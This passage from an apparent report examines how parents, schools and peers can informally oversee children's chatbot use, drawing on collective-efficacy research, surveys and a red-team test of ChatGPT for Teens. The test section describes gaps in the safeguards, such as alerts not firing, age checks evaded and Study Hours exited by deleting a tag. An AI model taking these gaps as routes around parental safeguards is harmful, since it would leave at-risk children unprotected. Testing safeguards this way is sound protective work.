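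For 16 months from July 2015, patrol officers used the time between emergency calls to get to know people at their assigned hot spots. They found 405 residents, business owners and local organisations who could help, brought them together at block parties, shared meals and meetings, and then worked with them on whatever the residents cared about, such as speeding cars at one hot spot. At another, a resident donated basketball hoops for the children. Officers spent just under six hours a month at each hot spot.

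The researchers surveyed about 300 people before the programme and about 300 afterwards. Compared with the control sites, people at the programme sites were more likely to have worked with neighbours on a problem and to have spoken to the police about one. The difference in joint problem-solving came mostly from a sharp fall at the control sites, since it hardly changed at the programme sites. The officers organised many of these activities themselves, so it is unclear how much would have continued without them.

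General collective efficacy, or what people expected of their neighbours, rose by about the same amount with the programme as without it, on a scale much like the Chicago one. Trust in the police showed no significant benefit either. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that efficacy may need longer than 18 months to grow, or that their questions were too broad for a programme about particular local problems. Slow growth is compatible with the Brisbane findings, where expectations were higher in a survey two or three years after people had taken action. The concern about broad questions fits the definition in *Neighborhoods and violent crime*, which ties efficacy to particular tasks. Both are only possible explanations for a disappointing result.

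Fear of crime also increased at the programme sites, according to *Building collective action at crime hot spots* (Weisburd, Gill and colleagues, 2021), the journal article on the trial. In the fuller 2018 account, however, people felt safer than before at both the programme and comparison sites, though the improvement was smaller where the programme ran. The researchers think that residents who saw officers on their street so often may have concluded that something was wrong. A school that holds repeated meetings about dangerous chatbots might unsettle parents in the same way, even if the danger has not grown.

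A second trial gives a more hopeful answer. *The Impact of Hot Spots Policing on Collective Efficacy* (Kochel and Weisburd, 2018) compared two approaches with standard policing across 71 hot spots. In one, officers worked with residents to solve problems, and in the other they patrolled more. Over time, a large increase in police presence appeared to bring modest gains in collective efficacy. Kochel and Weisburd attribute this to residents growing bolder when they see the police as a dependable resource. If they are right, informal control depends partly on backing from formal authority, which parents who confront an AI company seldom have.

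### When more reports mean more reporting

The Brooklyn Park trial had a measurement problem that would affect almost any programme of this kind. Officers encouraged people to contact the police, and the residents and others they recruited made more than 700 calls during the programme. On average, over a third of the recruits at each site had never called before. Crime could therefore appear to rise at the programme sites simply because people reported more of it.

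To estimate the size of this effect, Weisburd and colleagues subtracted recorded crimes from calls about crime and disorder, and compared the result during the programme with the result in the year before:

inflation = (calls during − crimes during) / (calls before − crimes before)

The programme lasted 16 months and the earlier period 12, so the ratio should have been about 16/12, or 1.33, if behaviour had not changed. It was 1.27 at the control sites and 1.67 at the programme sites. At the programme sites, where officers were encouraging people to come forward, calls had grown much faster than recorded crime.

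Without correction, the programme had no significant effect on crime. The researchers multiplied the crime count at each programme site by 0.76, which is 1.27 divided by 1.67. After this correction, crime fell by an average of four incidents per programme site and rose by 13 per control site. The difference was significant at the threshold they had set, which was more lenient than usual because 42 sites are too few to detect small effects reliably.

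They rightly call this result speculative. The ratio measures the growth in calls beyond the number of recorded crimes, but the correction assumes that extra reporting inflated recorded crimes by the same factor. It also takes 24% off the count at every programme site and nothing off the others, so if the factor is wrong, the correction could show a benefit where there was none. The trial gives good evidence that reporting changed, but only weak evidence that crime did.

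Tests of informal AI oversight will face the same difficulty. If a school teaches parents to recognise and report harmful chatbot replies, a successful programme will probably produce more reports, at least at first. An evaluator who measured harm by the number of complaints could mistake that success for failure. It would be safer to add a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. For instance, if the aim is to get a company to repair its chatbot, researchers could send the chatbot the same test messages before and after the parents' campaign, much as Common Sense Media did with its invented 14-year-olds.

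## What parents can see of a child's conversations with AI

A conversation with a chatbot has no witnesses, unlike a fight in the street. If informal control works only on what people can see, parents can learn little from the neighbourhood research.

But a lot of serious harm happened in private before chatbots existed, and sociologists have studied whether collective efficacy affects violence between partners, much of which takes place at home.

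### Violence behind closed doors

*The span of collective efficacy* (Browning, 2002) extended the Chicago research to partner violence. Browning combined the neighbourhood survey with homicide records and a separate survey in which Chicagoans reported violence in their own relationships. Where collective efficacy was higher, partners killed each other less often and people reported less non-lethal violence.

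*Intimate Violence in Community Context*, Browning's summary for the foundation that funded him, adds two findings that suggest how neighbours could affect violence they never see. Women in neighbourhoods with high efficacy were more likely to tell somebody about conflict in their relationship. The link between efficacy and non-lethal violence was also stronger where residents had little tolerance for violence between partners.

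Talk may therefore be how collective efficacy reduces partner violence. When a woman tells a friend, or the friend asks about a bruise, someone outside the home learns of the violence and can offer her a bed or call the police. A man who expects his neighbours to find out and think badly of him may also hold back. The review *Sociological Theories to Explain Intimate Partner Violence* includes a study that found more bystanders intervened in partner violence where collective efficacy was higher. Wright and Benson (2011) reanalysed the Chicago data and found that collective efficacy was still associated with less partner violence after they controlled for individual differences.

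The main evidence against this account also comes from Chicago. Block and Skogan (2001), in *Do Collective Efficacy and Community Capacity Make a Difference “Behind Closed Doors”?*, followed 210 abused women recruited in hospitals and clinics for an earlier study. They matched each woman's address to her police beat and to measures of informal control, local organisations and influence with the city government. Women in well-organised neighbourhoods with high efficacy were no more likely than the others to escape further violence or to seek help.

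Both results could be right. Browning looked at how much partner violence a neighbourhood has, while Block and Skogan looked at whether it stops once it has started, and the two may depend on different things. A sample of 210 could also miss a modest effect. The findings on talking are harder to reconcile, although telling a friend about a row is a much smaller step than seeking help after a beating. Block and Skogan also point out that a close-knit neighbourhood can make it harder for a woman to get away if she fears what people will think or if the local men support her partner.

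Research elsewhere gives little reason to expect a strong effect at home. In *Community cohesion and violence against women in Ghana, Pakistan, and South Sudan*, women in more cohesive communities had a lower risk of violence in public places, but cohesion had no association with violence by their partners. The study did not measure informal control, so it tests only half of the theory.

Talk seems even less likely to reveal a child's problems with a chatbot than to reveal partner violence. Neighbours may hear shouting through a wall, and a friend may ask about a bruise. An abused woman can also complain about her partner without confessing to anything herself, whereas a boy who tells his mother about an upsetting conversation with a chatbot has to admit that he was having it, and he may lose a companion he is fond of. In Browning's study, efficacy had more effect where people disapproved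 of partner violence, but that disapproval was aimed at the person doing the harm. When parents disapprove of AI companions, they are disapproving of something the child does, and the child may respond by saying less. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a stricter community will be better informed.

### How many children confide in chatbots, and who knows

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported on 24 November that about eight in ten UK children and two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety service Children of the Digital Age, gives the details. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who used the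 internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the past six months. Among those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% only to ages 11 to 17, and adds that 35% of child users use a chatbot every day.

American surveys give higher figures for personal use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who used AI, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

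The gap between 9% and 37% probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences in the children. A girl who once asked a chatbot why her friend was ignoring her has discussed a personal problem, but she might not say that she used it for company. The 37% also covers any kind of AI and even rare use. These figures don't measure harm. The lower ones are closer to measuring the reliance that worries parents, while the higher one is closer to the share of children who have told an AI system something private.

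Parents may know less about their children's AI use than they think. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did.

The 13-point gap between parents' and teenagers' reports of chatbot use could come entirely from parents who didn't know. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots, and about three in ten were not sure. Since 36% of the teenagers reported no use, every parent who gave a definite answer could have been right. The totals don't show how many parents were mistaken, but they do show that many don't know whether their teenager uses chatbots at all, and those parents can hardly know what their teenager tells a chatbot.

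About four in ten parents said they had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had done so, compared with 56% in higher-income households, so the families with the fewest resources may also have the least warning of problems. Only 18% of all parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, so teenagers who do this often have a reason not to tell their parents.

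In a Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to say. These answers about telling an adult came from about 140 children, so the true share who do so could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. They also leave out anything a child did not recognise as wrong, such as a chatbot that was always kind and gradually replaced the child's friends.

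Friends who ask might fill some of the gap, as they seem to for women in Browning's neighbourhoods. But 45% of AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who seldom or never felt lonely. The children most likely to confide in a chatbot may therefore have the fewest friends to notice.

### How parental controls work

Parents may learn from software what their children do not tell them. AI companies offer parental controls that let a parent limit a child's use and, in some cases, receive a warning. ChatGPT is a useful example because American children name it far more often than any other chatbot as the AI they use most. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes its controls in detail. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced the controls in September 2025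 and launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The teen version is a set of instructions, filters and settings, rather than a separate app, that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds.

After linking her account to her child's, a parent can set Quiet Hours, manage some settings and receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". OpenAI says the link can take several hours to become active, and this delay mattered a great deal when outsiders tested the link.

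ChatGPT must also treat the user as a teenager. If he gives his real date of birth when he signs up, teen mode turns on automatically. If he claims to be an adult, a machine-learning model estimates his age from how old the account is, when and how he uses it, what he talks about and what age he states. OpenAI says this can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Until then he gets some extra protection, but less than in teen mode.

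Once the link is active, signs of serious danger in the child's conversations are supposed to trigger a notification. The alerts cover suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI added alerts for eating disorders in August. A parent cannot tell from the phrase "limited high-risk situations" how alarming a message has to be to trigger an alert, or whether one message is enough.

ChatGPT's parental controls cover hours of use, settings and notifications. Parents cannot use them to read conversations, so between alerts they learn nothing about what their child has written or what ChatGPT has replied.

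All of this depends on the account, so it is fairly easy to avoid. A teenager can register as an adult, open a second account that his parents don't know about, or switch to another company's chatbot. Common Sense Media notes that he can also use ChatGPT without signing up. Some controls can be bypassed even on a linked account. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that a pupil could leave that mode by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT had put in front of his question.

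Alerts have a further difficulty that better engineering can reduce but not remove. Real emergencies are rare compared with the number of harmless conversations, so even accurate software will raise many false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 shows real danger, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations:

- Dangerous and flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
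- Harmless but flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of alerts that are justified: 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Eleven out of 12 alerts would frighten a parent for nothing and expose something private, perhaps an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for several worrying signs, but then it will miss a child who mentions suicide for the first time.

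Waiting for a pattern to emerge works better for some harms than for others. Children of the Digital Age describes an Ofcom discussion paper which suggests that the danger may lie in how a relationship with a chatbot develops, even when no single reply is harmful. Software that follows weeks of conversation might detect a pattern that a parent glancing at one evening's messages could miss. In a sudden crisis, however, there may be only one message that gives any warning.

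### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After the teen mode launched, its researchers ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, and in October they published results from more than 4,000 prompts. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that the testers posed as teenagers in crisis, including some with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or psychosis. To test the alerts, they created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat.

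None of their new accounts produced an alert, the testers report in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026). One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, told ChatGPT that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and kept talking about harming herself for 15 minutes. Another wrote that she needed to make a plan "to end it". Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. The researchers received four alerts in all their testing, every one of them on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

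They also tried to get ChatGPT to recognise teenagers who had registered as adults. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts mentioning things like puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to teen mode.

ChatGPT's replies were mixed. It refused sexual role-play, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. That advice could matter more than any alert for a child whose parents don't know anything is wrong. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share recommending a particular kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The prompts stayed the same, so they cannot explain the drops. The teen mode may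 have caused them, but OpenAI may also have changed other things about ChatGPT over the same weeks.

The researchers rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to restrict it to adults until its protections work. OpenAI rejected the findings and said that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls became active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no notifications.

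OpenAI's objection is serious. The Institute concluded from its four alerts that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. But an account with weeks of history has probably also been linked for weeks, so the same results would appear if alerts worked well on active accounts and the new accounts weren't active yet. Siegel's several older links count against that explanation, though how strongly depends on how many there were and what the testers wrote on them. Testers could easily check this by linking some accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then having each persona disclose a crisis for the first time.

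The age test has a similar weakness. It lasted one week, and OpenAI allows itself two, so the system might still have worked if the test had run longer. Even so, the test shows that a 13-year-old who lies about her age can spend at least a week without the full protections, even after telling ChatGPT her real age.

OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotlines to under-18s over the same period. That is compatible with the Institute's result, because the total could rise if ChatGPT had more teenage users, or recognised more of them as teenagers, even while the share of crisis messages that got a hotline fell. OpenAI also says it deliberately lets pupils leave Study Hours, which it never meant as a lock.

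The Institute has a stake in the issue, since Common Sense Media campaigns on children's online safety. It also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, which would more likely make it lenient than harsh. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links her child's account after a frightening evening has no working alert that night. Whichever side is right about the cause, a parent who gets no notification can't conclude that nothing is wrong.

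### Watching or asking

A parent who does not trust the alerts could read the chats on her child's phone or install software that copies them to her. But in the Common Sense Media survey, 75% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had asked about their health or body. A teenager is entitled to ask some of those questions in private, for instance about sex or a worrying symptom. If she knows that her mother reads everything, she may stop asking, or ask somewhere her mother can't look.

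Monitoring might also leave parents knowing less. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study of Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents by the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, which asked where parents' knowledge of their children's lives came from. How much parents knew was more closely linked to what their children chose to tell them than to the parents' questions or rules. If that holds for AI, a parent caught secretly reading one conversation could lose a much better source of information if the child then tells them less.

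But that study compared families at a single point in time, and a teenager who is doing well has less to hide. Good behaviour could therefore explain both the openness and the lack of trouble, much as disadvantage may explain both low efficacy and high violence in the neighbourhood studies. The study also covered ordinary teenage life, such as friends and evenings out, rather than conversations with an AI system that is available all night.

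Current advice to parents mostly favours talking with their children. In its March 2026 tip sheet, *AI Social Companions and Youth*, Children and Screens advises parents to let children describe their experiences without judgment and not to rely on parental controls. This advice is sensible, but the tip sheet does not test whether parents who follow it find out more.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that talking fails in the cases that matter most. Matthew Raine talked with his son several nights a week and still did not know he was suicidal, and Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts even from her therapist. A suicidal child may be especially unlikely to tell a parent, whatever the average 14-year-old does. The privacy argument is also much weaker for a young child. Few people would object to a mother reading what a chatbot writes to her eight-year-old, though many would if the child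 were 17.

An alert sent only in an emergency is meant to let a teenager keep nearly all of her privacy while still telling her parents about the conversation they most need to know about. It works better if she knows about it in advance, because discovering it later would feel like being spied on. But until a test shows that the alert reliably reaches a parent after a first mention of suicide on a linked and active account, families will still find out mainly by asking, which depends on the child being willing to answer.

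## How schools and groups of parents agree on acceptable use

A mother who discovers that her son has an AI girlfriend has to decide whether that is wrong and whether other parents would agree. If she thinks she is the only one who minds, she may say nothing to the school or to his friends' parents, who may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people in a group privately hold a view, but each believes that the others don't because nobody mentions it. Parents could easily be in this position over AI. Few of the American parents Pew surveyed were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, but a parent at the school gate has no way of seeing that. To find out whether parents misjudge one another, a survey would also have to ask them to guess what other parents think.

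Collective efficacy depends on parents knowing that they agree with each other, because a parent who speaks up has to expect some support. If a school writes to every family separately about AI companions, each parent learns the school's view but not whether other parents read the letter or agreed with it. If the head says the same thing at a meeting and most parents nod, each parent can also see that most of the others agree.

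One person speaking up can reveal that others agree. In February 2024 Daisy Greenwell, a British mother, wrote on Instagram that she did not want her eight-year-old to have a smartphone but felt trapped by what other families were doing. She and a friend, Clare Fernyhough, set up a WhatsApp group, which reached its limit of 1,023 members within 24 hours. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, takes the speed of the response as evidence that many parents already shared the concern. The response shows that Greenwell was far from alone, but a thousand volunteers from a whole country can't show what most parents at any one school thought.

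### What rules schools have

A school could spare parents some of this guesswork with a rule that everyone knows. Recent American surveys suggest that many schools have something in writing, but that fewer have a rule teachers, pupils and parents would all recognise.

Administrators give the most favourable picture of school AI guidelines. Nearly 80% of school districts' technology leaders said they had guidelines in a 2026 survey by the Consortium for School Networking, according to the opinion site American Courant, which adds that most teachers say they can't find them. The technology leaders and teachers may come from different districts, so their answers are only roughly comparable. But a 2025 Gallup survey cited in the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026) also suggests that many teachers lack guidance. It found that 60% of teachers had used an AI tool for work that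 school year, while 18% had received formal guidance on using one and 34% had received no guidance.

Parents are not much better informed. In a National Parents Union (2026) poll of 1,527 parents of public school pupils in May and June, 32% gave their child's school an A for communicating clear policies on technology and AI. That was the lowest share of As for any of the nine things they graded, although some of the other parents may have given a B. Education Week (2026) reports that teenagers also describe mixed or unclear expectations about using AI for schoolwork.

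The share of school districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, according to RAND surveys reported by Education Week (2025). It would have reached nearly three-quarters by autumn 2025 if districts kept to their plans. But a district can count towards these figures without having trained every teacher. *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (eSchool News, 2026) summarises newer RAND data showing that use by pupils and educators grew by more than 15 percentage points in one to two years, while training and policy lagged behind.

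Poorer schools may be further behind in providing guidance on AI. In an older RAND survey, 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools said their school or district provided such guidance, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools. Both figures are surely out of date, but if the gap has lasted, the schools with the fewest resources are also the least likely to have guidance on which to base an agreement.

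None of these surveys shows whether people at the same school would describe the same rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 students, but as separate national samples. MeriTalk SLG reports that 46% of the teachers said AI was generally permitted in 2024–25, up from 36% the year before. That could mean that the teachers in nearly half of schools all agree that AI is allowed, or that teachers at almost every school are about evenly divided, in which case few schools have a shared expectation. To find out, researchers would have to ask several teachers, students and parents at each school the same question.

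Pupils also form expectations by watching each other. In a Pew survey cited by Fortune (2026), 60% of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. Teenagers may overestimate how much their classmates cheat. But a pupil who thinks everyone else is cheating has less reason to do their own work, whether or not the belief is correct.

### From a written policy to a shared rule

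Ohio has gone furthest in requiring written rules. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) describes a state law that required every school district to adopt a policy on AI use by 1 July 2026. It also required the state's education department to write a model policy on appropriate uses for pupils and staff, which districts could adopt. A district could therefore meet the deadline without any discussion among its parents or teachers.

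Much remains to be settled after a school agrees on the wording of its policy. Suppose, for example, that a committee of teachers, parents and pupils adapts the state's model policy for their school. Pupils may use chatbots to brainstorm and to check grammar, but they may not hand in text that a chatbot wrote, and they must say what they used. A pupil who breaks the rule has to explain the essay to the teacher and write it again. After a second breach, the school rings home.

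A pupil might ask a chatbot for an outline and then write the essay himself. His English teacher might call that brainstorming while his history teacher calls it handing in a chatbot's work, and both could cite the school's policy in support. Unless the staff discuss cases like this, pupils will learn the rule by seeing who gets into trouble. The school also has to decide what counts as proof, since it may accuse a pupil who did nothing wrong.

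Even a perfect version of this policy would cover only schoolwork. The school has little say over what students do at home, so the policy wouldn't help a mother whose son talks to an AI girlfriend at midnight. Parents would have to agree on rules for home use among themselves.

### Ten families and one small difference

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how groups with almost identical preferences can end up behaving very differently. In his threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold.

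Suppose ten families are thinking about keeping their children off AI companions. One will do so whatever the others do. A second will do so if one other family has, a third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, which wants all nine others to go first. Once the first family acts, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have joined.

Now change the threshold of 1 to 2. The first family acts as before, but every other family is waiting for at least two, so nobody follows. Let F(n) be the number of families with a threshold of n or lower. If n families have joined so far, F(n) will have joined after the next step, and the process stops when F(n) = n:

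- **Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9:** F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3, and so on up to F(9) = 10. All ten families join.
- **Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9:** F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1. Only one family joins.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey of parents' attitudes would almost certainly miss the difference. Parents at a school where one family restricts AI companions may therefore have nearly the same attitudes as parents at a school where every family does. In the second group, an organiser could bring in all nine remaining families by persuading any one of them to join without waiting for others.

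Keeping a restriction private can hinder agreement as much as a higher threshold does, because families can only count the restrictions they know about. If the first family in the original group bans AI companions and tells nobody, the second family still counts zero and waits. Real parents don't count this exactly, and they will give more weight to the family of their child's best friend than to the family of a classmate the child never talks to.

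### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Parents may wait for others because they don't want their own child to be the one left out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put a price on being left out of social media. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw a random offer for some students, and a student would receive it only if her answers implied that she would accept it. This gave students a reason to be honest, because a student who exaggerated her price might miss an offer she would have liked, and one who understated it might have to give up the app for too little.

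They then asked the students to value the app in two other situations. In one, all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate their accounts. In the other, students chose whether all the participants, including themselves, should deactivate together. These are the average answers from current users:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
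| Leaving after the others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average user would want to be paid to leave a platform on their own, but would pay to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would rather it did not exist. A 2023 draft of the paper, since revised, gave slightly higher figures for TikTok, $59 to leave individually and $28 to have everyone leave.

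The full paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), includes a formula from which one can work out the cost of being left out:

value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being a non-user while others use it

For TikTok this gives 55 = −24 − (−79), so on average, being the only one to leave for four weeks is about $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus. For Instagram the figure is $53. Both figures are approximate because some students would have stayed on the apps even in a mass deactivation.

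The sample was not typical of users. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one chose to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of that happening for Instagram. Their doubt probably didn't create the result, because participants who thought the mass deactivation was more likely were willing to pay more.

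The numbers were different when users were asked a simpler, direct question, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying they would prefer a world without the app. Many users clearly feel trapped, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Their feeling isn't a general dislike of technology, since only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

The students were adults using social media, and the result may not carry over to AI companions. An AI girlfriend works just as well when none of a boy's classmates has one, so he loses less by being the only one without. His mother may not need to wait for other parents to agree. Using chatbots for homework is more like the trap. A pupil who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who hand in a chatbot's, and she might prefer a rule that stopped everyone, including her, from using one.

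### Parents' pacts on smartphones

Thousands of parents have tried to solve a similar problem with smartphones by agreeing to act together. Parents in Austin, Texas, started the Wait Until 8th pledge in 2017. Those who sign promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, though the pledge allows a basic phone for calls and texts.

The Wait Until 8th pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed. Until then, the organization keeps their names private. After the tenth signature, it sends each family the others' names and email addresses.

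This condition deals with the problem of the ten families because no family has to go first. Signing commits a family to nothing until nine others have signed too, so even the family with a threshold of 9 can sign safely. Both groups would reach ten signatures despite the one changed threshold. But if a grade has only nine willing families, the pledge never takes effect, and those nine may never find out who the others are.

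In Britain, Greenwell and her husband, Joe Ryrie, turned the response to her post into an organisation, Smartphone Free Childhood. Its Parent Pact, launched in September 2024, asks families to delay smartphones until at least 14 and social media until 16. It shows parents how many others in their child's class, school and county have signed, without waiting for a tenth signature. Parents can see support grow, but a page showing only one signature might put them off.

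Wait Until 8th had more than 130,000 pledges by October 2025. It also lists the schools with active pledges, meaning that at least one grade has reached ten families. More than 180,000 parents had signed the British pact by September 2026, according to Schools Week's *DfE to look at effects of primary pupils’ use of smartphones* (2026). These sign-up records don't show how many parents kept their word or whether the children were better off.

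National totals can hide how thinly the signatures are spread. Veramendi found that in schools with any signatures, the median share of families who had signed was 2%, or about six signatures in a school of 280 pupils. Only 372 of England's roughly 16,700 state primary schools had reached 20%. Campaigns seem to need at least one determined parent to succeed, and they can stall when that parent appears to be judging the others.

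The number of signatures can also understate how much behaviour changes. At Cunningham Hill Junior School in St Albans, smartphone ownership among final-year pupils fell from 75% to 12% within a year, and the head reports that it was 3% in the next year group. By June 2026, signatures had reached only about 38% of enrolment. Perhaps families who never signed still followed the others, as the threshold model would predict. But this is one school, and it drew attention because its results were striking.

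### Whether the pacts help children

Veramendi conducted the first econometric study of what happens to children after families sign a pact. He matched each of 329 English primary schools, where at least a fifth of families had signed, with three similar schools where fewer than 5% had. He then compared how the two groups changed after February 2024, when the movement began. Recorded social, emotional and mental health needs were about 8% lower in the high-uptake schools than expected from the trend in the matched schools. In the areas around the high-uptake schools, disability benefit claims for children's psychiatric conditions were about 6% lower than expected. Government officials decide those claims, so a change in how schools record pupils' needs can't easily explain that difference.

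Other details fit the idea that delaying phones helped. The drop in claims was larger for children aged 5 to 10, many of whom had no phone yet, than for those aged 11 to 15. Autism diagnoses recorded by the schools and depression among local adults hardly changed, as expected, since a phone pact should not affect either.

The timing is harder to explain if the pact caused the fall. Benefit claims were already about 4% lower than expected in 2024, but three of that year's four quarterly counts came before the pact's launch in September. Parents had been organising in WhatsApp groups since February, so some may have delayed giving their children phones before the launch. Even so, such a quick fall is surprising because families tend to keep these benefits for years. The estimated reduction for schools was also smaller under two other statistical methods, and neither could rule out no effect.

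Families who sign the pact may also differ from others in ways that matching doesn't account for. Some had probably decided to delay a phone before they heard of it, as Veramendi acknowledges. So even if the delay improved children's mental health, his study can't show how much of the delay came from parents agreeing to do it together. It also provides little evidence about poor families, since 10.5% of pupils in high-uptake schools received free meals, compared with 26% in low-uptake schools.

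Schools Week reports that England's Department for Education is planning a £2 million randomised trial of delaying smartphones for primary pupils, ideally lasting more than a year. The trial should give a clearer answer about the phones themselves. It will also test whether the delay causes harm, such as children losing supportive networks.

### Could a pact cover AI companions?

No pact on AI companions seems to have come close to these numbers. Parents and campaigners have mostly directed their demands at people in power. The *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions* addresses lawmakers and the AI industry. More than 260 organisations want a five-year pause on generative AI in schools, according to ParentMap's *The Push to Hit Pause on AI in Schools*. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group leading the campaign, plans to take that demand to education officials. Four Norms' *Parent-led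 Collective Action*, a collection of templates for parents, includes a letter asking a school to exempt a child from generative AI, but the letter doesn't commit parents to one another.

Delaying smartphones may keep some younger children away from chatbots, but they can still use them on a tablet or laptop. A pact aimed at AI companions would be much harder to check than one about phones. Children notice who has a phone, and their parents soon hear about it, but a classmate can use an AI companion without anyone knowing. Families could sign in good faith and still not know whether the others' children, or their own, had stopped.

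Parents might do better to promise something they can see each other do. For example, they could agree that anyone who finds a chatbot sending sexual messages or encouraging self-harm will tell the other families that day. Signing would at least show each parent that the others wanted to be told. It is less certain that they would then tell each other, since Brisbane neighbourhoods with higher expectations did not take more action.

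## When classmates, bystanders and volunteer moderators step in

Parents who have promised to warn each other about a dangerous chatbot still need one parent to give the first warning. Pupils could often raise the alarm sooner, because they see each other's screens and group chats. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what makes bystanders help. Most of their evidence comes from emergencies, bullying and online hate, and very little of it involves AI.

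### Five steps from seeing to acting

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley divided helping into five steps. A bystander has to notice an event, interpret it as calling for help, take responsibility, know how to help, and act. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with bystander intervention in cyberbullying*, point out that a failure at any step ends the process.

Every step can fail with AI. In the invented case, the classmate saw the fifteen-year-old's messages to his AI girlfriend about wanting to die only because he happened to see the screen, and the boy's other friends had no chance to notice them. The classmate may decide that the messages are part of a game, since the girlfriend is made up and the boy could be playing a character too. If he takes them seriously, he can still assume that the boy's mother knows, or that the company has staff who watch for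 such messages. If he decides that it is up to him, he has to work out whom to tell, and a report to the company may not bring anyone to the boy that night. Even if he knows he should go to a teacher, he may lose his friend by doing it.

Online settings make some of these steps harder. According to Arató, Németh and Macaulay (2026), in *To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene?*, witnesses can't always see how upset the victim is, and a large invisible audience lets each of them think that somebody else should help. With AI, a fake nude in a year group's chat may have a hundred witnesses, while a private conversation with a chatbot may have only one, who can't reasonably expect somebody else to help.

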